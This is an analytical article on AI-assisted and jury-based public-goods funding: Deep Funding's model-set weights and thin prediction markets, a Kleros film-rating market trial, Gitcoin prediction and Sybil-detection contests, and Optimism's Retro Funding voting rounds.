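The trial's winning model was used to choose most of the newcomers and then to set the weights at which trading in the project market began.

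Niemerg built the starting weights for the dependencies with language models, as he explains in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. He began with 13,099 links between projects and dependencies. Most were of little interest, because the tools that install software also record the dependencies of a program's dependencies. For each link, a language model searched the project's code for signs that the project did not use the dependency directly. This took hours and cost $10 to $15. Niemerg reports that the model discarded about 79% of the links and that 5,314 remained, but these figures conflict, since 5,314 is 41% of the total. The model then compared pairs of the remaining dependencies, arguing the case for each before choosing, and a formula turned its choices into weights.

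The organisers propose limiting future rounds to 128 projects. They assume that the value of projects follows Zipf's law, under which the second project is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the 128th 1/128 as much. Anyone could nominate a new project by depositing a bond, which they would risk losing if the market ranked the project too low. This would let people who believe in an overlooked project challenge the model's choice, if they can afford the bond.

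Market prices in the GG24 round did not look much like Zipf's law. With 98 projects, the law would give the leader about 19% of the money, about six times Foundry's share. The organisers argue that jurors should concentrate on the leading projects because "more money goes to top 10 than bottom 90". But if no project had more than 3.3%, the top ten had at most a third of the money. Either the organisers expected the jury to make the weights much more unequal, or they were describing the distribution they believed in rather than the market's.

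### How much money it takes to move a weight

The starting weights matter so much because of how the market maker works. The organisers concede that the amount of liquidity has "an undue influence" on the final weights. With too much liquidity, prices hardly change, and with too little, they swing wildly.

Suppose the market maker offers the same number of tokens at every step in price, and spending $100 moves a project's weight from 1% to 2%. If the organisers put in ten times as much liquidity, the same $100 moves the weight only to about 1.14%. The project then receives about $3,000 less, even though the trader's opinion hasn't changed.

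Low liquidity can make manipulation profitable, because the market's prices determine how the fund is divided. Suppose the 1% was right and the project's maintainer is the one who spends $100 in the thinner market. His tokens pay $67 when the jury settles the market, so he loses $33. But if the price stays at 2% until the organisers divide the fund, his project receives an extra $3,500. A rival who corrects the price would earn only the maintainer's $33, which is poor pay for the research needed to be confident that the price is wrong. On these assumptions, the market would need about a hundred times as much liquidity before the maintainer's loss matched his project's gain. Moving one project's weight by one percentage point would then take about $10,000, and honest traders would have to spend as much per point to correct the starting weights.

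In the status report, the organisers argue that a project that manipulates its own price only makes the market more resilient, because its losses become other traders' profits. That holds only if the losses are big enough to attract other traders. The organisers are looking at market makers whose liquidity grows with trading volume. This would help with the problem of choosing a fixed amount of liquidity, but a weight would still be worth a different amount to the project than to a trader.

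The final defence is the operators' own judgment. On Gitcoin's page for the round, they reserve the right to override the market's weights if they suspect manipulation, for example if models give all the weight to one repository. They also say that an evaluator's judgment may take precedence when a price is volatile. These rules are sensible in a thin market, but they leave the operators with the kind of discretion that the mechanism was meant to remove.

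### Fifty jurors and $1,500 of trades

Participation fell between the trial run and the real round, although the number of projects had more than doubled.

| | Trial run | GG24 round, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 45 | 98 |
| Comparisons between projects | about 700 | about 200 |
| Jurors | about 45 | about 50, of whom about 20 finished |
| Traders' money | over $10,000 staked | about $1,500 in trades |
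| Period for collecting votes | nine months or more | about three months |

Jurors had also given 50 judgments on originality and 240 on dependencies, bringing the total to about 500. Each repository appeared in an average of about 31 comparisons in the trial run but about four in the GG24 round, too few to average out a careless vote. A committee of three people also had to decide which judgments would count.

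Gitcoin asked each evaluator for ten comparisons between projects and three originality scores. Each took two to 20 minutes, so the full set could take from half an hour to more than four hours. The only reward was recognition. Anyone with a name registered in the Ethereum Name Service, which gives accounts readable names, could take part, but logging in with one could take ten seconds or fail. Niemerg reports that about 50 people logged in during the first three months and about 20 completed everything, which is consistent with the 200 comparisons at ten per person.

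Niemerg's voting app opened to the public in December 2025. Buterin and an Ethereum Foundation account both shared the announcement, but many visitors left without finishing. Most of the judgments came from jurors approached personally by Devansh Mehta, who led the programme. Almost all the data on dependencies came from sessions in which Mehta went through the questions with a project's maintainers, in person or on a call. Niemerg concludes that motivation was the main obstacle and that a better app cannot overcome it.

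Niemerg proposes making judging a condition of funding, so that each of the 98 repositories would need at least one person associated with it to complete the questions before it could receive money. This would bring in people who know the software well, but it would also fill the jury with people who have a stake in the answers. Every maintainer who marks down another project raises the share left for their own, and a maintainer who scores their own project's originality decides how much of its money it keeps. The proposal could work if the organisers kept maintainers away from questions about their own projects, but maintainers are the best-informed judges of those questions.

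Traders were even scarcer than jurors. Gitcoin reports that 1,028 donors gave $29,739 in the part of the round that used quadratic funding, which helped direct $200,000. They gave about 15 cents for each dollar they helped direct, while the $1,500 of trades in Deep Funding amounted to less than half a cent per dollar.

The low volume does not by itself mean the markets failed. Buterin had predicted that AI traders would make markets informative with as little as $10 in them. Deep Funding came close to that, with $1,500 spread over 98 projects, or about $15 each before subtracting the share that went to the originality and dependency markets. But trading may be light because the starting weights are already right, or because nobody looked. The status report gives the leading prices but not the opening weights, so it does not show how much the traders changed. If nobody had traded, the markets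 would have divided the $350,000 exactly as the trial run's winning model had proposed.

To attract more traders, the organisers planned another contest on Pond, a platform for machine-learning competitions, with $25,000 from Gitcoin to run it. Builders who did well would receive credits to trade on Seer. They could keep any profit, and if they lost money, they would only have to return what was left. These terms would again let people profit by entering twice, which the market was meant to prevent. Suppose one person controls two accounts with $500 of credit each and bets them in opposite directions. If one gains $200 and the other loses $200, the person keeps the $200 and returns $800 of the original $1,000, and Seer bears the loss. A builder with a single account also has less reason to be careful, because somebody else's money is at risk.

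### What happened after the status report

The GG24 contest had separate parts for project weights, originality and dependencies. According to the opening post of *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the organisers set aside $10,000 for the best written explanations. Entrants who submitted no explanation could not win any prize. In the dependency part, one entrant counted 162 rows labelled by the jury against 3,677 to predict, a sampling rate of about 4%.

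In the contest on project weights, an entry's score was the sum of the gaps between its weights and the jury's, so zero was perfect. Half the score was the share of the money that would have to move to match the jury. The entrant who later topped the public leaderboard says in the same thread that three months of adjustments reduced this score from 0.43 to 0.26, which still left about 13% of the money allocated differently from the jury's weights. On 3 June 2026, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. The entrant copied them, gave almost nothing to the other 48 and reached first place with a score of zero to ten decimal places.

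After that, the public leaderboard could no longer show which model best predicted jurors. The organisers planned to base the final ranking on votes they had held back, and an entry like this scores badly on those votes if jurors valued the other 48 projects. The copying would have done far more damage if the organisers had used the top public entry to divide money across the whole list, as a contest like this might, because nearly half the projects would have received nothing.

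The contest on project weights closed on 19 June 2026, and an entrant who was then third on the leaderboard wrote that he was still waiting for the final ranking. The organisers had said in the status report that they would publish the judgments, settle the markets and pay the traders only after Gitcoin's next round, GG25. As of early October 2026, no public report could be found of the settlement, the final allocations, the traders' profits or the contest's scores on the held-back votes, so it is unknown whether the prices in the GG24 round ended up closer to the jury's weights than the model's starting weights were. Gitcoin had planned to pay the projects in the quadratic part of the same round by 13 November 2025.

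## Smaller trials: film ratings, grant forecasts and fake-account detection

Kleros has already run a much smaller trial on the same market platform as Deep Funding, from the first trade to the final payout. The project, best known for a blockchain court with randomly drawn jurors, built an interface called Foresight and tested it in March and April 2026. Traders forecast how one person, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films. Lesaege is Kleros's co-founder and chief technology officer, and he also co-wrote the Deep Funding specification.

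### Sixteen films and one judge

In June 2025 Lesaege asked people on X to suggest films he would like or dislike, and shared his profile on Criticker, a film-rating site where anyone could study his earlier scores. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes the design that followed. Each film had a market on the percentile score Lesaege would give it if he watched it. A percentile of 65 means he liked it more than 65% of the films he has rated.

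Under the rules in Kleros's *Movie Score Predictions*, he would watch only five of the 16 films: the three with the highest prices, one drawn at random, and one he chose himself, with the prices as optional advice. Traders would neither gain nor lose on the other eleven. For each film he watched, UP and DOWN tokens would split a dollar according to his percentile rating. Anyone could report his rating by posting a bond, and anyone who disagreed could double the bond or appeal to Kleros's court. This procedure can catch someone misreporting his rating, but it can't detect whether the rating itself was sincere.

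Trading ran from 5 March to 3 April and drew 113 people. Kleros gave $25 in credit to holders of an attendance badge from EthCC, an Ethereum conference, and to people on a register of verified humans. A smaller group chosen by Lesaege received $50 each. He then watched the five films, and Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) compares his ratings with the closing prices and three other forecasts.

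| Film | Why he watched it | His rating | Market | Criticker | ChatGPT with his history | ChatGPT without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Highest price | 27 | 71 | 79 | 30 | 90 |
| *Alien* | Second-highest price | 23 | 70 | 86 | 55 | 88 |
| *Bacurau* | Third-highest price | 30 | 67 | 62 | 55 | 83 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random draw | 37 | 54 | 24 | 57 | 45 |
| *Demolition Man* | His own choice | 76 | 61 | 46 | 61 | 69 |
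| Average error | | | 32 | 38 | 19 | 39 |

The last column comes to 39, but Kleros reports about 42 over three runs of ChatGPT without Lesaege's history.

The market's six-point lead over Criticker, which Kleros describes as "a real signal, not noise", may come simply from the market's forecasts being less extreme. The market was closer on only three of the five films, and moving every Criticker score halfway towards 50 would have cut Criticker's average error to 27, better than the market's 32. Someone who knew nothing about films or about Lesaege could have forecast 50 for all five, since percentiles average about 50 across the films he has rated. That forecast would have missed by 22 points on average, and only ChatGPT with his history did better.

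The market's ranking of the five films was worse still. Kleros measured how far each film's predicted rank was from its actual rank, and the average gap was 2.4 places for the market, for Criticker and for ChatGPT without the history. That is the worst possible average for five films, and a random order would average 1.6. Lesaege's two favourites were the two that traders had priced lowest. But with only five films, one in six random orders would do equally badly.

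Trading does not seem to have helped either. Kleros reports that *Demolition Man* was the only judged film whose price moved in the right direction. A DOWN token on *Alien* cost about 30 cents at the close and paid out 77. Either traders missed this opportunity or the sums were too small to be worth pursuing.

### Why the prices were too high

Lesaege blames part of the error on his own records. He is more likely to watch films he expects to enjoy, and more likely to remember and rate the ones he liked. A new film is therefore compared with an unusually strong set, so an average film from a list of other people's suggestions should score below 50. Traders who estimated how much he would enjoy *Alien* without considering the films he would compare it with would have set the price too high.

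The rule for choosing films would have produced overestimates even with a perfect record of his viewing. Suppose he would rate all 16 films at 50, and each price is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The prices are right on average, but the three highest will average about 63, because upward errors put those films at the top. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. It affects any jury that examines the highest-priced items, in addition to the distorted incentives that arise when prices determine which bets count.

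A film drawn at random should also have been overpriced if Lesaege's records were the problem, but priced correctly on average if the winner's curse was the whole problem. The randomly drawn film, *Judge Dredd*, was overpriced by 17 points, compared with an average of 43 points for the top three. That would fit a mixture of the two explanations, but a 17-point miss on one film could easily be chance. A third possibility is that traders simply followed the films' reputations. *Alien* and *12 Angry Men* had the highest scores on Criticker as well as in the market.

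Kleros announced a second session in which Lesaege chose the candidate films himself. This should bring the list closer to the films he normally watches and rates, but it also narrows the test to films that already interested him. The winner's curse would still apply if he again watched the three highest-priced films. As of early October 2026, no published results of the second session could be found.

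The five-film trial showed that the software worked from the first deposit to the last payout, but it cannot show how accurate such a market is in general, especially since the prices determined which three of the films were chosen. The average error of 32 points probably overstates the error across all 16 films, because the favourites are overrepresented among the five. Kleros would learn more about the market if Lesaege watched another five films drawn at random from the remaining eleven than it did from the three favourites. Kleros also plans markets on what a professional appraiser would say a property is worth, where a larger random sample should be easier to arrange.

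### Forecasting a grant round

A year before the film trial, Gitcoin asked model builders to predict how much each project would receive in Gitcoin Grants 23 (GG23), a result that would become public without any jury. GG23, the round before the one that included Deep Funding, would distribute $1.5 million. Applications closed late on 31 March 2025 and donations opened at noon on 2 April, so entrants had 36 hours to study the final list of projects and make their predictions. According to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, Gitcoin and an Ethereum Foundation team each paid half of the $10,000 in prizes. There were 11 valid entries, and seven included the written explanation that the organisers required for a prize.

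The contest ranked entries by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and result. Gasquez, the critic of Deep Funding's contests, came first with 0.016, followed by Omniacs.DAO with 0.0173 and an entrant called Limonada with 0.018. The lowest-ranked entry scored 0.034. The chief technology officer of Pond, which hosted the contest, estimated that random guessing would score about 0.04.

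The retrospective does not give the unit of the scores. If they are shares of the whole pool, an error of 0.016 is about $24,000 per project, which is more than the average grant if more than 62 projects shared the money. Squaring gives the largest misses the most weight, so a few big grants may account for much of the error. Random guessing is also a weak baseline for a funder with years of records. A better one would give each returning project its share from the previous round, but the retrospective does not report that comparison.

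The leading models relied mostly on data from earlier rounds, such as how many people had given to a project and how much each gave, along with measures of the project's online popularity. Omniacs.DAO, in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge*, describes turning the text of each project's page into a list of numbers and feeding these to a program that combines many small decision trees. Another entrant in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge* combined past funding with Gitcoin's own matching formula.

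That formula was part of what the models had to predict. Gitcoin's version of quadratic funding gave less weight to groups of closely connected donors. It also used a model from Passport, an identity service, to look for people donating from many accounts. According to a Gitcoin proposal on Goverland, a site for following DAO votes, the model compares an account's transaction history with those of known humans and known fakes and scores it from 0 to 100. The "ground truth" in this contest was therefore the choices of many donors, adjusted by the formula and the Passport model. Every project's result became known, so entrants could not gamble on the jury skipping a question, and the contest did not test whether a small sample of judgments is enough.

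The organisers suggested that the winning model could estimate what a project would have received in a round it did not enter, flag projects that did much better than predicted, or supply a replacement allocation after a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many to gain votes or money. But a model trained on past rounds will predict that new projects will do badly, so an honest newcomer with sudden support would look suspicious. If Sybil attackers succeeded in earlier rounds, the model would have learned to predict that their projects will do well.

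One of the organisers also argued in the discussion that a popular but ineffective project might get a lot of money from a round and little from the winning model. The contest gave no reason to expect this, because it rewarded models for predicting what the round would pay each project, and popularity was among the features they used. A model that predicted less funding for popular but ineffective projects would have lost points whenever donors funded them anyway.

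The retrospective concedes that a funder choosing among several allocations might pick the one that favours its friends, and that nobody has designed a rule to prevent this. A reader replied that he had seen no demand for simulated rounds and asked who would pay for them. The organiser answered that grant money had dried up, which made demand hard to test. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that Buterin thought the challenge was worth refining and wanted to see a prediction-market version.

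Organisers had already tried such markets on a funding round for Filecoin, a blockchain for storing files. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes two markets, one on which projects would finish in the top 10% by funding and one on which would finish in the bottom 10%. Traders were noticeably more active in the top-10% market. A funder that wants forecasts mainly to find weak projects may therefore have to pay extra for those forecasts.

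### Finding fake accounts

Ethereum Foundation staff also used the name "distilled human judgement" for a contest to detect Sybil wallets, with a deadline of 1 June 2025 and $20,000 in prizes. Passport and DappRadar, a company that tracks blockchain applications, supplied more than 10,000 hand-labelled wallets, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be a Sybil. Entrants built models to predict these scores, and the organisers hoped to apply the models to unlabelled wallets.

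Prizes depended on an entry's leaderboard score and on the quality of the written explanation entrants had to post on Octant's forum. Most entries used fixed rules or conventional models, so the organisers particularly invited attempts with language models, even if they scored worse. The announcement did not give the leaderboard's formula, and no public account of the winning entries could be found as of early October 2026, so it is unknown whether the contest produced a better detector than Passport's existing one.

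Ten thousand labels are enough to train and test an ordinary classifier, but the score still measures agreement with the labellers. Passport, now called Human Passport, has a commercial interest in fake-account detection. Gitcoin created the service and spun it out in 2024, and Human Passport says it was later sold to the identity company Holonym. According to Human Passport's *What is a Sybil?*, its own models compare wallets with proprietary lists of verified Sybils and humans. If the contest's labels reflect the same ideas about what a fake account looks like, a model could win by repeating Passport's mistakes.

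People who create fake accounts also adapt to the test. Lesaege's opinion of *Alien* does not depend on how ChatGPT predicts it, but a Sybil attacker who reads that a winning model looks for wallets funded on the same day can fund them a week apart. Publishing the explanations helps attackers as well as other builders and reviewers. Old labels would then be of little use for detecting new attackers, even with a model that fits those labels well.

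### When private knowledge of the judge helps

Of these three trials, only Foresight compared a public market with a model that had private information about the judge. Lesaege's own ChatGPT, which remembered his preferences and ratings, had an average error of 19 points, compared with 32 for the market. Nearly two thirds of the difference came from *12 Angry Men*, where ChatGPT missed by three points and the market by 44. On the other four films, ChatGPT missed by 23 points on average and the market by 29, while a constant forecast of 50 would have missed by 21.5. ChatGPT's ranking of the films, which was off by an average of 0.6 places, was better evidence that it knew his taste.

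Kleros labels this forecast "Clément + ChatGPT" and does not say when he made it or how much he contributed. If he saw a forecast of 30 for *12 Angry Men* before watching it, that may have influenced his rating of 27. The other ChatGPT runs could use his public Criticker profile, but ChatGPT still forecast 88 for *Alien*. The version with memory may have had private information about him, or it may only have made better use of his public ratings. Giving an ordinary model his full public rating history and recording its forecasts for all 16 films before he watched any would help to distinguish these explanations.

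Private information about the judge should matter most when the judge's opinions differ from the general view, as Lesaege's did on *Alien*. It should matter much less in a contest like GG23, where the result combined many donors' choices, and records of earlier rounds were public. Passport would have had an advantage in the Sybil contest because it knew how it had chosen its labels and the entrants did not.

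Lesaege's ChatGPT forecast a rating of 55 for *Alien*. At the closing price, a trader who trusted that forecast would have expected to make 15 cents on each 30-cent DOWN token. But Lesaege, who had the model, was also the judge, and few people would bet against someone who decides the answer. Kleros could use his model's forecasts without letting him trade by opening each market at the forecast. It would have to hide the prices from him until he had watched the films, so that the forecasts didn't influence his ratings.

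## Optimism's badgeholders: human juries without models

Kleros's judge had five films to rate, whereas Optimism has asked groups of 22 to 145 people to divide money among as many as 643 projects at a time. Optimism is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records them there. No models forecast the groups' answers, so Optimism's records show the workload that Buterin hoped to reduce by having jurors judge only a small sample.

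Optimism calls the programme retroactive public goods funding, or Retro Funding, because it pays for work that has already proved useful. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes Buterin's reason for paying afterwards: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Developers and investors who expect such payments can put up their own money beforehand. Badgeholders, whom Optimism also calls citizens, decide the shares. They are supposed to follow the principle "impact = profit", meaning contributors should earn as much as the value they add.

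*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) puts total funding for the first four rounds at over $100 million. Optimism paid in its own token, OP, from Round 2 onwards.

| Round | Voting | Money | Projects | Voters | How votes set the awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2021 | $1 million | 76 | 22 | Quadratic vote |
| 2 | March 2023 | 10 million OP | 195 | 69 | Mean of the voters' allocations |
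| 3 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 30 million OP | 643 | 145 | Median of the amounts voters named, with at least 17 votes |
| 4 | June–July 2024 | 10 million OP | 230 | 108 | Voters choose and weight metrics |
| 5 | Sept–Oct 2024 | 8 million OP | 79 | 111 | Median share within a category |
| 6 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 2.4 million OP | about 90 | 138 | Median share within a category |

The number of projects in Round 6 is an estimate from the number of votes.

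### From a small panel to a crowd

Voting in Round 1 was quadratic, so each extra vote for the same project used more of a voter's credits than the one before. Buterin (2021), in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, described the voters as something between a small board and a fully public vote. He counted 22 participants, while Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1* lists 24 badgeholders. The voters funded 58 of the 76 nominated projects. The median award was $14,670, and the top tenth began at about $37,000, only two and a half times as much.

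In Round 2, each badgeholder divided 100% of the pool among projects, and Optimism averaged the ballots. A project's award therefore depended heavily on how many voters had noticed it. If ten of the 69 voters knew a project and gave it 2% each, it received about 29,000 OP. A project that 40 voters knew and liked just as much would have received four times that. The median badgeholder backed only 30 of the 195 projects, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023). All 195 received something, because 1% of a single ballot was worth about 1,450 OP.

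Optimism also tried grouping small contributions into "collections", lists that gave each person a weight. The list for one Ethereum upgrade left out some contributors, although OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software, had worked closely on the upgrade. One Ethereum developer wondered whether he should now choose his tasks with Optimism's rewards in mind. Deep Funding's jurors face a similar problem when they divide a project's credit among its dependencies, since few people know enough about the details.

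Optimism changed three things for Round 3. It replaced the mean with the median of the votes a project received, so that badgeholders who ignored a project no longer lowered its award. It required a project to receive at least 17 votes to be paid. It also let badgeholders publish lists of proposed awards, so that others could rely on their expertise. These changes did not reduce the number of projects, and 643 reached the ballot even after badgeholders removed 967 applications, many of them spam.

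### Five minutes per vote

*RetroPGF 3* (Cuesta Cañada, 2024), Optimism's review of that round, reports that the median badgeholder in a survey had spent 16 hours on the round, or a minute and a half for each project on the ballot. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, a group that analyses data on open-source software, examined 21,813 anonymous votes in *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024) and found that the average voter had voted on about 200 projects. At 16 hours, that is less than five minutes per vote, before subtracting time for meetings and struggling with the voting software. If all 145 badgeholders voted, the average was about 150 projects, or just over six minutes each.

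Voters gave an opinion on roughly a quarter to a third of the projects, and nobody knows how many of these they had examined. They called the practice "spray and pray". Cuesta Cañada reports that voters tended to pick applications they already knew and liked. In Cervone's data, projects with at least 36 votes also received higher median votes. This doesn't prove that reputation raised the awards, because good projects tend to become well known. But in a small, unrepresentative poll, badgeholders reported receiving an average of more than 15 private messages from applicants, many of whom were worried about reaching 17 votes.

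The lists did not solve the problem. Most of the 20 most-used lists gave no clear reasons for their amounts, and badgeholders could include their own projects. Optimism recommended that they disclose this, but a handful used their lists to promote themselves. A list stood in for the voter's own judgment, much as a model does in distilled human judgement. But nobody compared the lists with careful verdicts, so badgeholders faced no penalty for making a thoughtless list.

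Using the median also meant that small votes from supporters could reduce a project's award. Suppose 17 voters each vote to give a project 100,000 OP. If 18 others who know little about it but wish it well then vote 5,000 OP each, the median falls from 100,000 OP to 5,000 OP. Something like this happened to Modular Crypto, which had 18 votes above 25,000 OP, 31 smaller ones and a zero. Aestus Relay received only 22 votes but ended up with a higher median because few of them were small.

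A single vote could also matter a great deal. Immunefi had 52 votes and a median of 130,000 OP, and Cervone calculated that removing one zero vote would have raised the median to 165,000. The two middle votes must therefore have been 95,000 and 165,000, so one additional vote could have moved the median anywhere between them. On average, a zero vote cost a project about 2,000 OP.

Immunefi received six votes of zero and seven of at least 500,000 OP. Cervone found 33 projects with at least two votes at each extreme. He suspected that the clearest source of division was whether a project had taken venture capital. Badgeholders were judging past work and didn't have to forecast, but they also disagreed about what counted as impact or as a public good, so more time per project would not have removed all the disagreement.

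Averaging over these differences kept the gaps between awards modest. A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, compared with a median of 45,000. Protocol Guild's 660,000 OP came to about 6,000 for each of its more than 100 contributors, while 112 individual applicants received about 15,000 each.

### Smaller ballots

After a round of voting on metrics, Optimism had voters assess projects again in Round 5, which covered software and research for the OP Stack, the code that runs its own and related networks. It randomly assigned each voter to one of three categories of 20 to 30 projects each, and added expert guest voters. This relieved the worst of the overload and stopped voters from choosing which projects to vote on, but they still gave awards of similar size. Cervone reports in *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* that 80% of voters gave money to every project in their category.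 The top project, go-ethereum, received 235,000 OP, and the lowest-ranked received 37,000.

A flat distribution rewards applying several times. Nethermind, a team that builds Ethereum software, received 248,000 OP in Round 3 and 438,000 for two applications in Round 5, although the pool was less than a third as large. libp2p, a project for connecting computers directly, received 298,000 OP and then 384,000 for four applications. Some of these teams may have done more work in the meantime, but Deep Funding's organisers feared this pattern when they kept multiples in their jurors' votes.

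Round 6, on contributions to governance, produced a steeper distribution of awards. Only 12% of voters supported every project in their category. Cervone (2024), in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)*, suggests that voters had learned from the previous round, and that the voting page had nudged them by offering a steep curve as the default. If the default affected votes, the page's designer also influenced the awards.

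Cervone used his own group, Open Source Observer, as an example of how voters favour visible work. It received 88,000 OP for its reports, the highest award of the round, and 36,000 OP for the data systems behind them, which took much more effort. Voters read the reports, but few would have had reason to look at the data systems.

Both rounds relied on voters to skip projects in which they had a stake. Voters logged 19 conflicts among 2,926 votes in Round 5 and 79 among 4,170 in Round 6. Optimism had classified 56 of the Round 5 voters as experts, so at least 37 experts reported no conflict with any project in their category. Random assignment may have kept many of them away from their own work. But without an independent check, nobody can tell whether the count is low because voters had few conflicts or because they didn't report them.

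The voting rule gave even disinterested voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Optimism took the median share for each project and then scaled the medians to add up to 100%. Suppose Ana thinks that projects A and B deserve 50% each and C nothing. One other voter gives them 90%, 10% and 0%, and another gives 20%, 20% and 60%. If Ana votes honestly, the medians are 50%, 20% and 0%, which scale up to 71%, 29% and 0%. If she instead gives A 20% and B 80%, the medians are 20%, 20% and 0%, which scale up to the equal split she wanted. *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof* adds that such votes also mislead anyone who uses them to learn what voters prefer. A model trained on Ana's ballot would wrongly learn that she prefers B to A.

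### Voting on metrics, then on algorithms

For Round 4, Optimism limited the awards to applications that run on its network and related networks, since blockchains record how much people use those applications. Badgeholders chose from 16 metrics, such as transaction fees or the number of trusted users, and gave each a weight, instead of choosing from a list of projects as before. Software then calculated each project's award. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that voting took an average of two hours, down from 16 in Round 3. In its survey, 71% of badgeholders thought the metrics were more accurate than individual reviews.

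The choice of weights strongly affected how unevenly funding was distributed. In *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)*, Cervone found three groups among the 108 voters. A project at the 90th percentile received nine times as much as the median project. The ratio would have been 16 if everyone had voted like the quarter who concentrated on transaction fees, and six if everyone had voted like the fifth who preferred flatter scales.

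Some voters did not understand what they had chosen. Four metrics came in a logarithmic version, which narrows the gaps between projects. Optimism's review gives the example of a project with 1,000 transactions that receives half as much as one with 10,000. On an ordinary logarithmic scale, it would receive three quarters as much. Half would be right only if the scale started at 100 transactions, so a voter would have needed to know where the scale started, not only that it was logarithmic.

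Voters' ballots also didn't match their general principles. In a survey before the vote, 39% preferred rewarding the quality of activity on the network and 16% preferred rewarding its growth, yet growth metrics received 41% of the weight and quality metrics 9%. Only 38 badgeholders had answered the survey, and Cervone thinks the available measures of quality may have been poor. Voters could express a preference only if somebody had built a metric for it.

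In 2025 Optimism went further and had badgeholders vote on which complete scoring algorithms to use. Open Source Observer wrote the algorithms for Season 7's two missions, one for applications and the other for developer tools. Among those for applications, "Acceleratooor" favoured fast growth and "Goldilocks" favoured steady use. Optimism paid the rewards monthly. Cervone reports in *Analyzing the impact of Retro Funding Season 7* that 200 of 325 applicants received a share of the 8 million OP budget for applications.

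Builders liked the regular payments, but Optimism ended the vote after one season. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* explains that badgeholders found the choice too abstract and that many had picked whichever algorithm favoured the projects they liked. Open Source Observer continued to maintain the algorithms under the Optimism Foundation's oversight. Citizens, who had set each project's award less than two years earlier, kept only a vote on the programme's budget and scope.

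### Setting a formula and judging cases

In Round 4, badgeholders chose what to measure and a formula then decided every case, whereas jurors who spot-check models judge only individual cases. Both methods let a few hours of human work determine hundreds of awards, but they require different skills.

A juror judging a case needs to know about only one project, whereas a badgeholder voting on a formula has to foresee how it will treat hundreds. Optimism's experience suggests that people use cases even when a ballot asks about formulas, because voters checked how their favourite projects would fare and chose formulas to suit them. Some badgeholders had already complained about this in Round 4. The problem is that voters chose the cases themselves, whereas a jury that draws its cases at random would test the formula on projects no juror had picked.

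Judging individual applications also helps when the data miss something. Some applications create a new address for each customer, and in Round 4 the software that identified trusted users could not tell these addresses from bots. Badgeholders could have reduced the weight of the trusted-user metrics, but they could not have corrected the error for those applications alone. Jurors who were assigned one of them could have given it a higher award, and a model that recognised the problem would have gained on its rivals. But the gain would show only if the sample included enough of these applications.

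By a rough calculation, this could save more than two-thirds of the work. Round 3's 145 badgeholders worked about 16 hours each, or 2,320 hours in total. If a jury judged 64 of the 643 projects, with five people spending two hours each on every project, it would need 640 hours, or about four and a half per badgeholder. Each of those projects would get ten hours of attention, almost three times the Round 3 average, but the jury would not review the other 579. Its 64 verdicts would probably be enough to identify a poor model, but not to tell reliably which of two good models is better.

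A published formula helps the people who receive the money, because they can read the code before they start work and see what to improve. In Optimism's view, frequent large changes to the algorithm make the rewards too unreliable to build a business on. An open contest in which a different model wins each time would have the same drawback, even if each winner predicted the jury better than the last. But when the formula is known, applicants can aim at the metric without doing useful work. Badgeholders worried about this in Round 4, and an audit found 20 problems among the 94 projects that had qualified for a bonus for open-source code.

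Open Source Observer's review of the first rounds proposed using metrics to propose awards, having experts adjust them, and then tuning the metrics to match the experts' decisions. This is close to distilled human judgement, except that the experts would see the proposed awards before giving their opinions, and no rival models would compete to predict those opinions. Optimism hoped eventually to let several organisations propose algorithms, which would add that competition.

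The review also concluded that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable and bad at saying by how much. Deep Funding's jurors showed the same weakness when they gave inconsistent multiples. When a reader asked for the evidence behind the review's conclusions, Cervone replied that he had no access to the raw surveys but could offer screenshots from the discussions after each round. He also conceded that nobody had yet shown that retroactive funding produces better results than other methods. Optimism had no independent measure of a correct award, so its satisfaction surveys could not show that metrics were more accurate.

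### The case for many human judges

Voters sometimes use knowledge that no metric records. In *Retro Funding 5*, a thread of voters' explanations, one voter noted that Solidity's developers were not members of Protocol Guild, while most teams that build Ethereum client programs were. Funding both the Guild and one of its member teams would pay some people twice, but the voter knowingly gave the client teams something extra. Usage statistics would not have revealed the overlap. A model could learn the membership from public pages, but only if its builder realised that it mattered.

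Supporters of large juries also argue that Optimism never tested them properly. *Joan's RPGF5 Reflections*, a non-expert citizen's account of Round 5, describes how Optimism told the experts not to interact with the non-experts so that it could compare the two groups. Replying to Open Source Observer's review, another commenter argued that this kept citizens from doing their job, which is to question experts, weigh their answers and reach a rough consensus. In this view, well-informed citizens who know when to call on experts would judge better overall than any group of experts. Optimism's earlier rounds give this some support. Badgeholders in Round 2 valued the calls where they compared methods, although the much larger group in Round 3 had mixed opinions of the meetings.

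Discussion takes time, however, and a shortage of time had already pushed voters towards quick judgments. A small sample of cases would help, because jurors could use the time saved to talk to experts. But jurors who discussed cases would also influence one another. Five who agreed on a verdict together would provide less independent evidence than five who worked alone, and the organisers would no longer learn how often jurors disagree.

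In a further argument about legitimacy, the same commenter said that citizens with real power have a reason to learn, ask questions and point out problems, while those without it become apathetic. Random sampling would weaken this incentive less than a vote on algorithms did, since each verdict would visibly affect the choice of model. Most applicants would still have no human reader, which some might find harder to accept than a hurried one.

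### The programme in 2026

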